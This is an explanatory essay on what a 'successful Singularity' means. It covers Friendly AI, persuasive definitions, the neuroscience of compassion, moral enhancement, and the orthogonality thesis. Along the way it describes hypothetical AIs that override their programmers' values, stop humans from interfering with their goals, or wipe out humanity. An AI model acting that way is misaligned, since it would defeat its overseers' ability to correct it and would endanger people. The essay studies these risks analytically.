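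Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. He imagines a planet where the Dexters want everybody to drive on the right, the Sinisters want everybody to drive on the left, and the issue is violently political. Both sides ultimately want fewer accidents, so the Friendly traffic controller should find out which side of the road causes fewer accidents and send the cars there, without anyone having to settle the politics first.

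This is a sensible way to state a goal before you know the facts, but it works only where people want the same thing underneath. Yudkowsky had to invent the planet because he couldn't think of an interesting real issue that people argue about entirely in those terms. His example of a hard case is a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request. Two people could agree on every fact about the patient and still disagree about whether the doctor acted kindly.

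For such cases he asks more of the AI. A perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if one of its programmers were mistaken about what that was. A "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them were mistaken, and would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy. The programmers' description of a good outcome is therefore only an attempt, which the AI may improve on. In 1999 he had also been willing to let the AI decide what to do next, but the AI of 2001 could get it wrong, because its behaviour would still have to match what people would roughly call friendly.

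Yudkowsky admits that he has not said what Friendly behaviour is. One short summary he used to give included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant it for people, not as an instruction to a machine. He thought people know more about Friendly behaviour than they can put into a paragraph. For example, a sceptic might object that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis could turn the Solar System into computers, killing everyone. The objection works because everybody who hears it, including the sceptic, can already tell that this would be unfriendly.

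Even then, he saw Friendly AI as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls advising in 2001 that people should build a design they knew would be Friendly rather than one they were unsure about, just to be sure. He did not yet know whether a superintelligence could really spend its existence turning everything into paperclips. He changed his mind when he began to think of intelligence as a physical process that steers the future towards some outcomes and away from others. Such a process could steer towards any outcome, depending on what it had been set up to prefer. He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out the human species and converted everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

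By the 1999 definition, that future would have been a Singularity, and arguably not a failure, because it contains a transhuman with more than enough power to prevent catastrophes. Intelligent life also still exists in the Solar System, if one counts the AI. Survival and power are therefore a poor standard unless one specifies whose survival and what the power is for. Yudkowsky kept working on what the power should be for, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he revised his account of what Friendliness should aim at.

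### Abundance

The phrase "successful Singularity" appears in the title of *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, the fifth post in a series that Anissimov and Mijic wrote for GOOD magazine in the winter of 2009–10. Anissimov, then the Singularity Institute's media director, wrote this post. He opens with Good's remark about the last invention, including the proviso that the machine be docile. He then assumes that programmers have solved two extremely difficult problems, how to describe intelligence in algorithms and how to ensure that the resulting minds are friendly to humans, and asks what the benefits would be.

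His argument has five steps:

1. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, while transistors switch more than two billion times a second.
2. The main obstacle to AI is software. Once people have the software, there will probably be enough hardware to run many copies, and to run them fast.
3. These AIs could work on medicine, engineering, economics and even diplomacy, and could run simulations in moments that would take human researchers years to build.
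4. Combined with machines that can manufacture almost anything, this could raise the whole planet to a Western standard of living or better, on clean power.
5. So immense wealth and knowledge are likely if people create AI.

Step 2 does not fit his own figures very well. He puts the brain at 10^17 operations a second and a $10,000 desktop supercomputer at 933 billion, roughly a hundred thousandth as much. At that price, the hardware for a single human-level mind would have cost about a billion dollars. The largest supercomputers he mentions had passed 10^15 operations a second, a hundredth of his figure for the brain. The problem is only one of timing. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every sixteen months, about the pace Kurzweil reports, a brain's worth of computing would cost $10,000 after some 22 years. An AI might also need far fewer operations than a brain.

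Step 3 is more doubtful. Anissimov cites research from Lausanne in which people improved at a visual task as much by imagining it as by practising on real images. He takes this to suggest that an AI could make large gains by practising in its own simulations, even without a body, once it had absorbed enough information about a field. That may be true of skills, but new knowledge is different because a simulation of a drug in the human body can only be as good as the biology that went into it, and somebody eventually has to try the drug. Anissimov partly concedes this when he says that robots would in time carry out direct experiments.

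But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AI is friendly. Fast transistors don't make an AI likely to use its abilities on human diseases, or to share the results with the whole planet and not only with its owners. Anissimov can reasonably assume friendliness, since he is asking what would follow from success. His conclusion that wealth and knowledge are likely "if we create AI" is too strong, though, because he has argued only for what friendly AI could do.

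He does not think wealth and knowledge would be enough. He writes that the real question is whether our wisdom will keep pace with them and whether we can avoid conflict in a world of abundance. A civilization with immense power still has to decide what to use it for. He ends by suggesting that some combination of human and machine intelligence may bring us closer to the answers.

This is an odd thing to leave open after assuming that the AI is friendly. Yudkowsky's truly perfect Friendly AI would be a better moral philosopher than its programmers, so it would bring wisdom with it. Anissimov seems to imagine a more modest AI, a very capable helper that cares about human interests but leaves the big decisions to humans. Such an AI could cure every disease and still serve a society that used its new wealth to fight. So "friendly" can mean only helpful, or wise as well. If the AI only has to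 be helpful, a Singularity could go as planned and still turn out badly because of what people do with it. If it also has to be wise, its makers have to know what wisdom is, or at least how to build something that could find out.

### Utopia by definition

A blogger who writes as Singularity Utopia (2013) gives the most demanding definition. *Singularity Defined and Refined* describes the Singularity as "a colossal intelligence explosion, limitless intelligence, which creates utopia". By this definition, a Singularity cannot be unsuccessful, because an intelligence explosion that left people poor or killed them would not count as a Singularity.

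The blogger has an argument for putting the two together. Intelligence is the source of all technology, and technology is what overcomes scarcity, so all scarcity is at bottom a shortage of intelligence. People fight and oppress one another because things are scarce. Explosive intelligence would therefore end poverty, conflict and authoritarian control. As evidence the blogger quotes Ramez Naam, who has written that innovation is the one resource that grows the more we use it. (This is the same Naam who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion.)

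Parts of the argument are plausible, since inventions have ended many shortages. But while intelligence may be necessary for every technology, it isn't sufficient, because even a brilliant design takes energy, materials and time to build. People also fight over things that no invention can multiply, such as a holy city or political power. And whoever controls an intelligence that could end scarcity for everyone might choose not to use it that way.

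None of these objections can apply if utopia is part of the definition. The philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term *persuasive definition* in 1938 for a definition of this kind, which gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping the feelings that people attach to it. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* describes his best-known example, in which two people discuss a friend. One says that he lacks culture, because he has had little education, converses badly and has few literary references. The other replies that he is far more cultured than many educated people, because he has imagination, sensitivity and originality. The second speaker wants the first to admire the friend more, so he keeps the word "cultured", which expresses admiration, and changes what it describes, without reporting any new facts about culture.

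"Singularity" is not a perfect example of Stevenson's move, because many people who use the word don't admire the thing. The blogger comes closer with "intelligence", which nearly everybody admires, by asking whether colossal intelligence is really intelligent if it fails to create utopia. In the ordinary sense it could be, since a machine that outperforms every scientist and general is intelligent whatever it does to us. If "intelligence" also has to mean doing good, we no longer know that the machines people are building will be intelligent.

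With "Singularity", the danger is that a reader uses both meanings in one argument:

1. AI is improving so fast that an intelligence explosion is likely.
2. An intelligence explosion is the Singularity.
3. The Singularity creates utopia.
4. So utopia is likely.

Step 2 is true if "Singularity" means an intelligence explosion. Step 3 is true by definition if the word means an intelligence explosion that creates utopia, but step 2 then needs a separate argument that the explosion will be the good kind. Trends in computing cannot show that. The definition matters in practice because the website the blogger writes for aims to make the Singularity happen sooner, which is an excellent aim by the blogger's definition but could be disastrous by Good's.

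The blogger replies that people are free to refine words and that no definition is a commandment from God. "Awful" once meant full of awe, and "egregious" once meant outstanding. Anissimov had said people should stick to the "original documents" about the Singularity, which the blogger compares to treating them as scripture.

That is fair but incomplete. *Definition (4)* defends the second speaker in Stevenson's example on similar grounds. The first speaker also has a definition, and uses the prestige of the traditional one to exclude the friend. The second speaker's meaning has since become a respectable sense of "culture". Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1998) points out that even Stevenson accepted that people can make this move legitimately, so a critic needs some way to tell when they have not. Pruś and Aberdein (2022) later argued that a definition's persuasive force comes from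 its context, not its wording.

The blogger Singularity Utopia uses the new definition to make a prediction. The blogger says scarcity will end, rather than waiting to see whether an event brings about utopia before calling it the Singularity, and attributes fears of robots killing humans to a failure to understand what the end of scarcity involves. The blogger is less tolerant of Singularity University's own refinement, in which the Singularity is merely dramatic technological change, and calls it a corruption of meaning, but proposes open debate rather than a ban.

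### Can we specify success in advance?

Singularity Utopia also rejects the idea that the Singularity is unpredictable, arguing that advanced intelligence should make everything easier to understand. This doesn't follow, since an advanced intelligence might not want to explain itself. But the blogger is avoiding a real problem, which is that it seems pointless to specify what should come after the event if nobody can see past it.

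How serious this is depends on how much unpredictability one has in mind. In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians' mailing list, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He said that this leaves the form of the posthuman world entirely open, and that he enjoyed speculating about it. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been pressing him on the point, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge still liked to use the word.

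People could judge even a literally unknowable future by a standard they had set beforehand. Someone in 1900 could have said that the twentieth century would be a success in one respect if far fewer children died. That person would not have foreseen antibiotics, but we can still check, and the century met that standard. Similarly, Yudkowsky can say that he wants a future free of involuntary pain without knowing what anyone in it will be doing.

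A standard of success is not enough to act on, because Yudkowsky's method of choosing between plans requires a probability for each future as well as a value. If the future were absolutely unpredictable, even people who agreed on what success was couldn't say that one action made it even slightly more likely than another.

Under Vinge's weaker claim, someone who knows what a superior mind wants may have some idea where it will end up, as with the chess machine. This is the best reason for trying to define success through the AI's goals, as Yudkowsky did after 2001, rather than by planning the future. This approach also requires getting the goals right. Muehlhauser and a co-author later drew on moral psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, which makes this much harder than choosing a word such as "friendly" to describe them.

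The words in the standard may also stop having a clear meaning. Suppose minds after the Singularity can copy themselves and merge, as Vinge expected. If somebody makes a thousand copies of herself and later deletes one that wants to go on living, has there been an involuntary death? If everybody merges into a few vast minds, has humanity survived? We can describe both cases today and still not know the answers, so the difficulty isn't one of prediction. Standards that demand more are likely to face more such cases. "Don't destroy all intelligent life" is easy to apply to almost any outcome, but people would still have to decide nearly everything about what counts as meeting "create utopia".

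One could leave those decisions to whoever is alive at the time. They will know far more than we do, and we have reason to be modest, since many educated people in 1700 would have described a good future that still had slaves in it. But the process that produces the future also shapes the people who judge it. For example, an AI could make everyone content by changing what they want, and they would then consider the Singularity a great success.

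The alternative is to fix the standard now and risk making our own mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky's truly perfect Friendly AI was supposed to avoid both dangers by keeping what we care about and correcting what we get wrong. Suppose such an AI told its makers that one of their most basic values was a mistake. It might understand something they didn't, or it might have a fault they had missed. They would have to decide which using the values it had questioned.

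## Why measure success by intelligence and compassion?

Under one proposal, a Singularity is successful if the minds that come out of it are both more intelligent and more compassionate than ours. This standard excludes worlds that lack minds that use their power well. For example, a world with one very powerful mind and no people could count as a Singularity by Yudkowsky's 1999 standard, and a world of immense wealth could still be at war.

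If we measure success by intelligence and compassion, we can ask of any being that can suffer, whatever its body is like, whether the minds around it notice its suffering, want to help and know how. Unlike a description of utopia, this standard doesn't require us to decide now how future beings should live, or whether a person who makes a thousand copies of herself has survived.

People who favour combining intelligence and compassion disagree about how the two are connected. Some treat compassion as part of intelligence, some expect it to develop along with intelligence, and some think engineers have to add it on purpose. If compassion is part of intelligence, engineers can concentrate on making minds intelligent enough, but if they have to add it, a laboratory that works only on intelligence may build something terrible.

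### Intelligence, with and without values

Yudkowsky describes intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is the ability to steer the world towards outcomes that rank high in the agent's own preferences. He measures it by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieves. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the agent has in effect halved the set of possible outcomes ten times. Two programs that reach equally good outcomes have equal optimization power, but one that needs a thousandth of the other's computing is far more intelligent. The ability also has to extend to many fields, which a chess program's doesn't.

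In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes similar definitions by other AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Kurzweil defines it as using limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. None of these definitions specifies the goals, so a mind that spreads malaria could be as intelligent as one that wipes it out.

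Understanding other people still counts under these definitions, because an agent that can't predict people will fail at most things that involve them. But it counts only as far as it helps the agent get what it wants.

The philosopher David Pearce wants a broader concept. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, lists six abilities that a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have:

- combining what the senses deliver into a unified picture of the world;
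- being a self, or something that does the same job;
- taking the perspective of other minds;
- telling what is important from what is trivial;
- reasoning in many states of consciousness, including dreams;
- the logical, mathematical and verbal pattern-matching that IQ tests measure.

He thinks faster computers clearly speed up only the last of these. The fourth makes a value judgment part of intelligence, and Pearce admits that what matters is "hugely contentious".

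### Feeling with people and feeling for them

Neuroscientists distinguish empathy from compassion. *Empathy and compassion* (Singer and Klimecki-Lenz, 2014) defines empathy as sharing another person's feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, while knowing that the feeling is the other person's. Sharing a feeling without that knowledge is emotion contagion, which babies already show. The paper also separates empathy from theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. A good poker player, for example, needs theory of mind to work out what opponents intend, but doesn't need to share their feelings.

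In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) describes compassion as concern for another's suffering and a desire to relieve it, without necessarily sharing the sufferer's emotion. If a friend is terrified before an operation, empathy makes you frightened too, while compassion makes you want to sit with her.

Empathy can also go wrong. If you share someone's suffering so intensely that it seems like your own, you may mostly want to get away. Singer calls this empathic distress. She thinks it causes the exhaustion that nurses and other carers call "compassion fatigue", and that compassion protects against it.

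Part of her evidence comes from Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist who had meditated for many years. In a brain scanner, he thought about neglected children in an orphanage, whom he had seen in a documentary the day before. When he only shared their pain, he reported great distress, and the regions that usually respond to other people's pain became active. When he turned to compassion, he felt warmth and a strong wish to help, and different regions became active, which researchers associate with reward and affection.

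One monk can't tell us much about other people, so Olga Klimecki and colleagues ran a similar study with beginners in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013). One group trained in empathy and then in compassion, while a control group practised memory techniques. Everyone watched videos of people suffering. After the empathy training, participants felt worse while watching, and brain regions involved in sharing others' pain were more active. The compassion training then reversed the increase in negative feelings, increased positive ones and engaged a separate brain network.

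The study was small. It compared 25 women with 28 others, without assigning them at random, according to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*. Each training consisted of a six-hour course and practice at home, and the amount of practice did not correlate with any of the results. The study measured feelings and brain activity, which are not the same as helping.

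*The Compassionate Brain* (Klimecki and Singer, 2017) describes a related experiment without the empathy training. One group silently wished happiness and health to a benefactor, themselves, a friend, a neutral person, a difficult person and finally all beings. The control group memorized words by placing them along an imagined route through Zurich. Those who trained in compassion had more positive feelings when they watched the videos afterwards, but just as many negative ones as before, so the training probably hadn't made them indifferent to what they saw.

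The much larger ReSource project, which Singer led, followed 332 people who were new to meditation for up to nine months. Compassion grew most after three months of exercises in care, and theory of mind after three months of exercises in taking other people's perspectives. Only the exercises in care made people behave more altruistically. These results are a good reason to list compassion separately from social understanding, at least for humans.

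One reason to ask for compassion and not just empathy is that a superintelligence that shared the pain of eight billion people might mainly want the pain to stop, and could achieve that by ignoring them. A compassionate one would want the people to be better off.

### What each quality does for the other

The basic argument for combining the two qualities is simple:

1. More intelligence makes a mind better at achieving its goals, whatever they are.
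2. It therefore increases a mind's power to do harm as well as good.
3. So whether more intelligence is an improvement depends on what the mind wants.
4. Compassion includes the wish to relieve suffering, so it gives a mind at least one good use for its power.
5. But good intentions can fail badly without knowledge. For centuries, doctors who wanted to help their patients bled them and made many of them weaker.
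6. So a good outcome needs minds with both qualities.

Intelligence and compassion combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. A mind that cares deeply but understands nothing does little good. Making a cruel mind more intelligent makes matters worse, whereas in a sum the extra intelligence would always raise the total. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm open their paper on the goals of AI with a similar remark by Theodore Roosevelt, that to educate people in mind and not in morals is to "educate a menace to society".

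Step 4 is only the claim that compassion is one good motive. Honesty and fairness are good motives too, so a defender of the proposal has to explain why compassion should come first. Probably the best answer is that compassion is concern for the beings themselves, so it gives a superintelligence a reason to care what happens to creatures that can't bargain with it, punish it or do anything useful for it, which might include all of us after an intelligence explosion.

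### Is it dangerous to become cleverer before becoming kinder?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu applied this reasoning to human enhancement. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, reasoning and other mental abilities by technical means, and moral enhancement does the same for moral motives or judgement. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* they summarize and defend their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

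1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress gives more and more people the means to do enormous harm, up to ending all worthwhile life on Earth.
3. In a huge population, a few people are bound to want to, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still by speeding up science, until effective moral enhancement exists.

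Persson and Savulescu illustrate step 1 with driving. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will have the chance to save as many, because saving lives requires being in the right place when they are in danger. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and falls when one is taken away.

The bioethicist John Harris called step 1 "manifestly absurd". He argued that if a madman is about to set off a doomsday machine, somebody can save the world just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answered that the madman would end worthwhile life for good, while the rescuer would save it only until the next threat. This seems right, because there are ways to make sure that everyone dies but no way to make sure that everyone will always be safe.

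Step 3 requires more than raising average compassion, because it depends on how compassionate the least compassionate of the powerful minds are. Suppose one person in a million would use a world-ending weapon. If ten people have such weapons, the chance that one of them would use it is about one in 100,000. If ten million have them, we should expect ten who would. A moral enhancement that reformed nine in ten of those people would still leave one on average, and about a 63 percent chance of at least one.

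Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that only general cognitive enhancement and traditional methods such as upbringing and education reliably make people more moral. He expects little from attempts to target moral emotions directly. He therefore sees better morals as largely a result of better thinking, whereas Persson and Savulescu treat moral enhancement as a separate requirement.

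They see no need to choose between cognitive and moral enhancement, because society could use cognitive enhancement to speed up science and direct some of that science towards moral enhancement. They add that putting cognitive enhancement on hold would hardly be coherent for them, since science may need it to discover moral enhancement in time. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese turn this point against them, arguing that putting moral enhancement first would threaten its own development.

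### The freedom to do wrong

Harris also worries about freedom. He calls the gap between knowing the good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom", and likes to quote God's statement in *Paradise Lost* that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". If a drug or gene made wrongdoing impossible, people would be safe but could no longer take credit for behaving well.

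*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, argues that Milton's line gives supporters of moral enhancement little reason for concern. If the line means that people are already good enough, it is clearly false. If it means only that they can be good, they may still need help, because temptation often stops them from being good.

The dispute is sharper over the God Machine, which Persson and Savulescu imagined as a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the morally atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say that people would keep extensive freedom under such a machine, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restrictions. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris asks whether something can deserve the name of moral enhancement if it takes away the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

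Harris has a strong case that the God Machine should not be called a moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* cites the philosopher Thomas Douglas's definition, under which a moral enhancement should leave a person with better motives. The God Machine might stop a would-be murderer from acting without changing his motives at all. A society that relied on such a machine could have no murders without being any more compassionate.

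The objection is weaker against treatments that change motives. Somebody who comes to care more about strangers still has to work out how to help them, and can still decide not to. Persson and Savulescu similarly say that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Most of us have friends who would never torture anyone, and we don't consider them unfree. If engineers design a new mind to be compassionate from the start, there is no earlier character whose freedom they have taken away.

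*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated at all. It argues that anyone who aims to improve a person's mind must aim partly at certain moral goods, because a mind cannot flourish without them. If so, no one can quite aim at purely cognitive enhancement, and wanting to be more intelligent might partly mean wanting compassion or something close to it.

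### Choosing compassionate people, or building compassion in

Anissimov treats compassion as a separate requirement for the Singularity. In *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?*, the seventh post of the series for GOOD, he offers two ways to meet it. If the Singularity begins with enhanced humans, the people in charge could radically enhance the most compassionate and selfless candidates first. If it begins with AI, engineers could build in deep, stable empathy, and perhaps leave out the usual self-centred goals.

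He argues that humans look down on weaker beings because natural selection often rewarded animals that oppressed the weak, not because some cosmic force makes powerful beings do so. Vegans show that real altruism is possible even for us. An engineered mind wouldn't have this evolutionary history, so it would have no special desire to discard its empathy. He adds that humans should certainly hope such a mind is possible, given how we treat animals.

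This is a reason to think that a kind AI could remain kind. It doesn't make an AI kind to begin with, because a mind that has no urge to oppress anyone may also have no urge to help. Anissimov doesn't claim otherwise, and proposes that engineers put the empathy in. In Singer's terms, they would do better to put in compassion, and Anissimov's hope that the AI would benefit humanity suggests that he meant compassion.

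The plan to select people depends on how well anyone can measure compassion. Suppose a test correlates with real compassion at 0.5, which would be quite good for a personality test, and that both follow a bell curve. People who score in the top one in a thousand would, on average, be only about compassionate enough to reach the top 5 percent. Roughly one in forty of them would be less compassionate than the average person. With superhuman power at stake, candidates would also have a strong reason to fake their answers. Selection would probably improve the odds of choosing compassionate people, but it couldn't guarantee much about any one of them.

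Kurzweil is more relaxed, because he thinks things are already moving in the right direction. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that evolution, which for him includes technology, moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Believers say God has these same qualities without limit, so he thinks evolution is always approaching this idea of God but never reaches it.

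On this view, the same long process produces both more intelligence and more compassion. Compassion is a separate result, since Kurzweil's definition of intelligence mentions only goals and resources. If the process does produce both, nobody would have to choose between candidates or design anything special, which would be very good news. However, although Kurzweil can plot the price of computing over a century, nobody has comparable data for love. Even if love has increased so far, the trend could depend on features of human life that machines won't share, such as having children.

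### Pearce: to understand pain is to care about it

Pearce doesn't think that anyone has to add compassion to a sufficiently complete intelligence. He starts from the obvious counterexample. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, and they know that their victims suffer, but they don't care. His answer is that they don't know it fully. His argument, slightly reconstructed, has five steps:

1. Intelligence includes the ability to represent the world adequately.
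2. Other beings' experiences are part of the world.
3. To represent an experience of pain adequately, a mind has to feel something like it.
4. A mind that feels your pain as its own can't go around hurting you wantonly.
5. So a mind with complete intelligence won't hurt anyone wantonly.

Pearce's model for step 3 is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get cut. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far more powerful version. Pearce says that by that standard, ordinary people are perhaps "quasi-sociopaths" too. Each of us experiences the world as centred on ourselves, which he considers a factual mistake that evolution favoured.

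Steps 1 and 2 are attractive, because a mind that knew every physical fact about a burn but not that burns hurt would be missing something important. But step 3 requires more than knowledge. A doctor who has often been in pain can understand a patient's pain without feeling it during the examination. Step 4 also has a gap, because people who feel another's pain as their own may turn away from the sufferer, as they do in empathic distress, or accept the pain for the sake of something they want more, as marathon runners do with their own.

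Pearce partly allows for this. He says that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia can still act badly because their understanding is limited in other ways, and that a superintelligence would have no such limits. He also cautions that a full-spectrum superintelligence would not favour humans, any more than it would favour one race of humans. It might rebuild your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", even if you had not wanted that.

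He thinks no ordinary digital computer can become such a mind, because computers aren't conscious. He expects our descendants to become such minds by editing their own genes, with AI as a tool. He acknowledges that his account of consciousness, which involves quantum effects in the brain, is not mainstream. Readers who reject it can still accept the five steps and apply them to conscious machines, if there are any.

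Pearce also considers quicker biological methods but finds them inadequate. MDMA (Ecstasy) makes people affectionate, but only briefly, and it may damage neurons. The hormone oxytocin increases trust, but it can strengthen loyalty to one's own group and so make people less friendly to outsiders. Pearce concludes that kindness to all sentient beings requires both empathy and systematic reasoning, so he too asks for compassion and intelligence, though he counts both as intelligence.

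### Care as the driver of intelligence

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, reverse the usual order. They come from Buddhist studies, biology, psychology and AI, and they argue that care is what makes intelligence grow. They define their terms like this:

- *Stress* is the gap between how things are for a system and how they would be at their best.
- *Care* is concern for the relief of stress.
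- *Intelligence* is the degree of capacity to identify and seek that relief.

Any living thing has some intelligence and some compassion. A bacterium works to manage the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns, but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away two months from now. A human can pursue goals that extend beyond her own death. Doctor and colleagues use the term "cognitive light cone" for the region of space and time that a being's goals can cover, and they compare intelligences of any kind by its size.

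If a being treats other beings' stress as its own concern, its goals become broader, so by this measure it becomes more intelligent. Greater intelligence then helps it notice more beings that need care, so compassion and intelligence increase each other.

Their biological example is how cells join into a body. Channels let molecules pass directly between the insides of some neighbouring cells. When an injury causes a burst of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to the next without any marker of which cell was injured. A connected cell that hurts its neighbour is therefore soon affected itself. The paper explains that the cells are still as selfish as before, but the self they serve is bigger. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as growing the right number of fingers.

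The Buddhist part of the paper gives a version for minds, based on the Bodhisattva, someone who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. In the tradition the paper draws on, the Bodhisattva comes to see that there is no lasting, separate self, and so no reason to give any one self special attention. Caring for everybody then comes as naturally as caring for oneself did before. The Bodhisattva's two drives, care and insight, are not separate in essence. The paper translates *duḥkha*, usually rendered as "suffering", as "stress", and it recommends the vow as a practical design principle for AI.

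For Doctor and colleagues, compassion makes intelligence grow and is also part of what intelligence is. They therefore treat it neither as an extra requirement nor as something that intelligence produces by itself. If care makes intelligence grow, the Bodhisattva is a good model for advanced AI, according to an article on Buddhistdoor Global.

The argument's weak point is the word "care". In the paper's technical sense, a tyrant who plans an empire for the next thousand years cares about a great deal, because his goals cover continents and centuries. His light cone is bigger than that of a nurse who wants her patients to get through the night. Widening one's goals makes one more compassionate only if the new goals include relieving other beings' stress. The paper does recommend this, but a bigger light cone doesn't ensure it.

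The paper also isn't quite clear about how much ability care involves. It allows a being to care about states too distant for it ever to affect, but elsewhere it describes concern as being willing and able to spend energy on something. If wishing is enough, a child who wants world peace has a very large light cone but very little of what most people call intelligence. If ability is necessary, some of it must come from something other than care.

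The cells are also a weaker example of compassion than they seem. Cells that can't tell whose injury it is resemble people experiencing emotion contagion. Human compassion works better when the helper still knows who is suffering. The Bodhisattva is closer to human compassion, because after the insight into no-self the world again appears to contain separate individuals who need care.

### Recent proposals for AI that cares

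*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to turn the idea into something engineers could use. Its "Boundless Care" builds on Doctor and colleagues and on Buddhist writings about *mahākaruṇā*, or great compassion, in which care for one's own group widens to take in everyone. The paper expresses it as a quantity for an AI to minimize:

F = ∫ q(s,w,u) ln [ q(s,w,u) / ( p(o|s,w,γ) p(s,w|u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

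In formulas of this type, q stands for the system's current beliefs and p for its model of how things work. The system's observations are o, the state of the world is s, its possible actions are u, and the well-being of others is w here. F is large when the beliefs fit the observations badly or differ greatly from the model's predictions. The new element is γ, the weight that the system gives to signals about others, which the designers raise when others are in distress. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of size e in judging someone's distress adds ½γe² to F. Raising γ from 1 to 10 makes the same error add ten times as much.

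This would make the system pay close attention to suffering. Compassion also requires a wish to help, which has to come from another part of the formula, because a system can reduce its errors by accurately predicting that people will go on suffering. For example, the designers could set p(s,w|u) so that the system expects others to be well, and it would then act to make that expectation true.

Some leading AI researchers have reached similar aims without drawing on Buddhism. At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. Hinton therefore treats care as a requirement separate from intelligence, which developers have to build in. Maternal instinct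 is not an ideal model for universal compassion, because a mother's devotion is mostly to her own child.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he favoured an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that people feel empathy because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, since that is the most efficient way. If so, some empathy might develop along with intelligence, with little extra work. But a person can also use his own mind to model someone else's without caring about them, as a poker player does to win an opponent's money.

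## Does greater intelligence bring greater compassion?

Pearce and Kurzweil both expect minds to become more compassionate as they become more intelligent. If they are wrong, someone has to make minds compassionate by other means, preferably before the minds are too powerful to correct.

There are three claims to test here: that a superintelligence without compassion is possible, that such a mind is likely given how people actually build AI, and that people who set out to build a compassionate superintelligence could succeed. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence for one claim as if it settled another.

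### Hume's side

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If you believe a glass contains poison, you will leave it alone only if you also want to live. You can use reason to work out how to get what you want, but on this view reason doesn't determine what you want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to AI. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls it the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. (A final goal is something a mind pursues for its own sake, and not as a means to something else.) With one step added to apply it to compassion, the argument runs:

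1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. A mind can use this skill in the service of any final goal.
3. Greater intelligence may give a mind new beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, but beliefs alone don't give it new final goals.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
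5. Relieving suffering is only one possible final goal, so a mind could be superintelligent and not care about suffering at all.

One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might come to understand people extremely well, if only to keep them from interfering with the count. It would know that they suffer and what would help, but it would have no reason to help unless doing so made the counting easier.

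The words "more or less" allow for some real exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception gives us much reason to hope for compassion, because a superintelligence has plenty of memory and indifference to suffering isn't a complicated goal.

Step 3, Hume's theory, is the controversial one, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Somebody might also build a mind so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires but still steers the world very effectively.

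Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why he talks about intelligence rather than rationality. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as anybody would, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he minds the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can grant that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning. A mind that is indifferent to everyone else's pain might likewise be irrational in some deep sense, but we would still have to deal with it.

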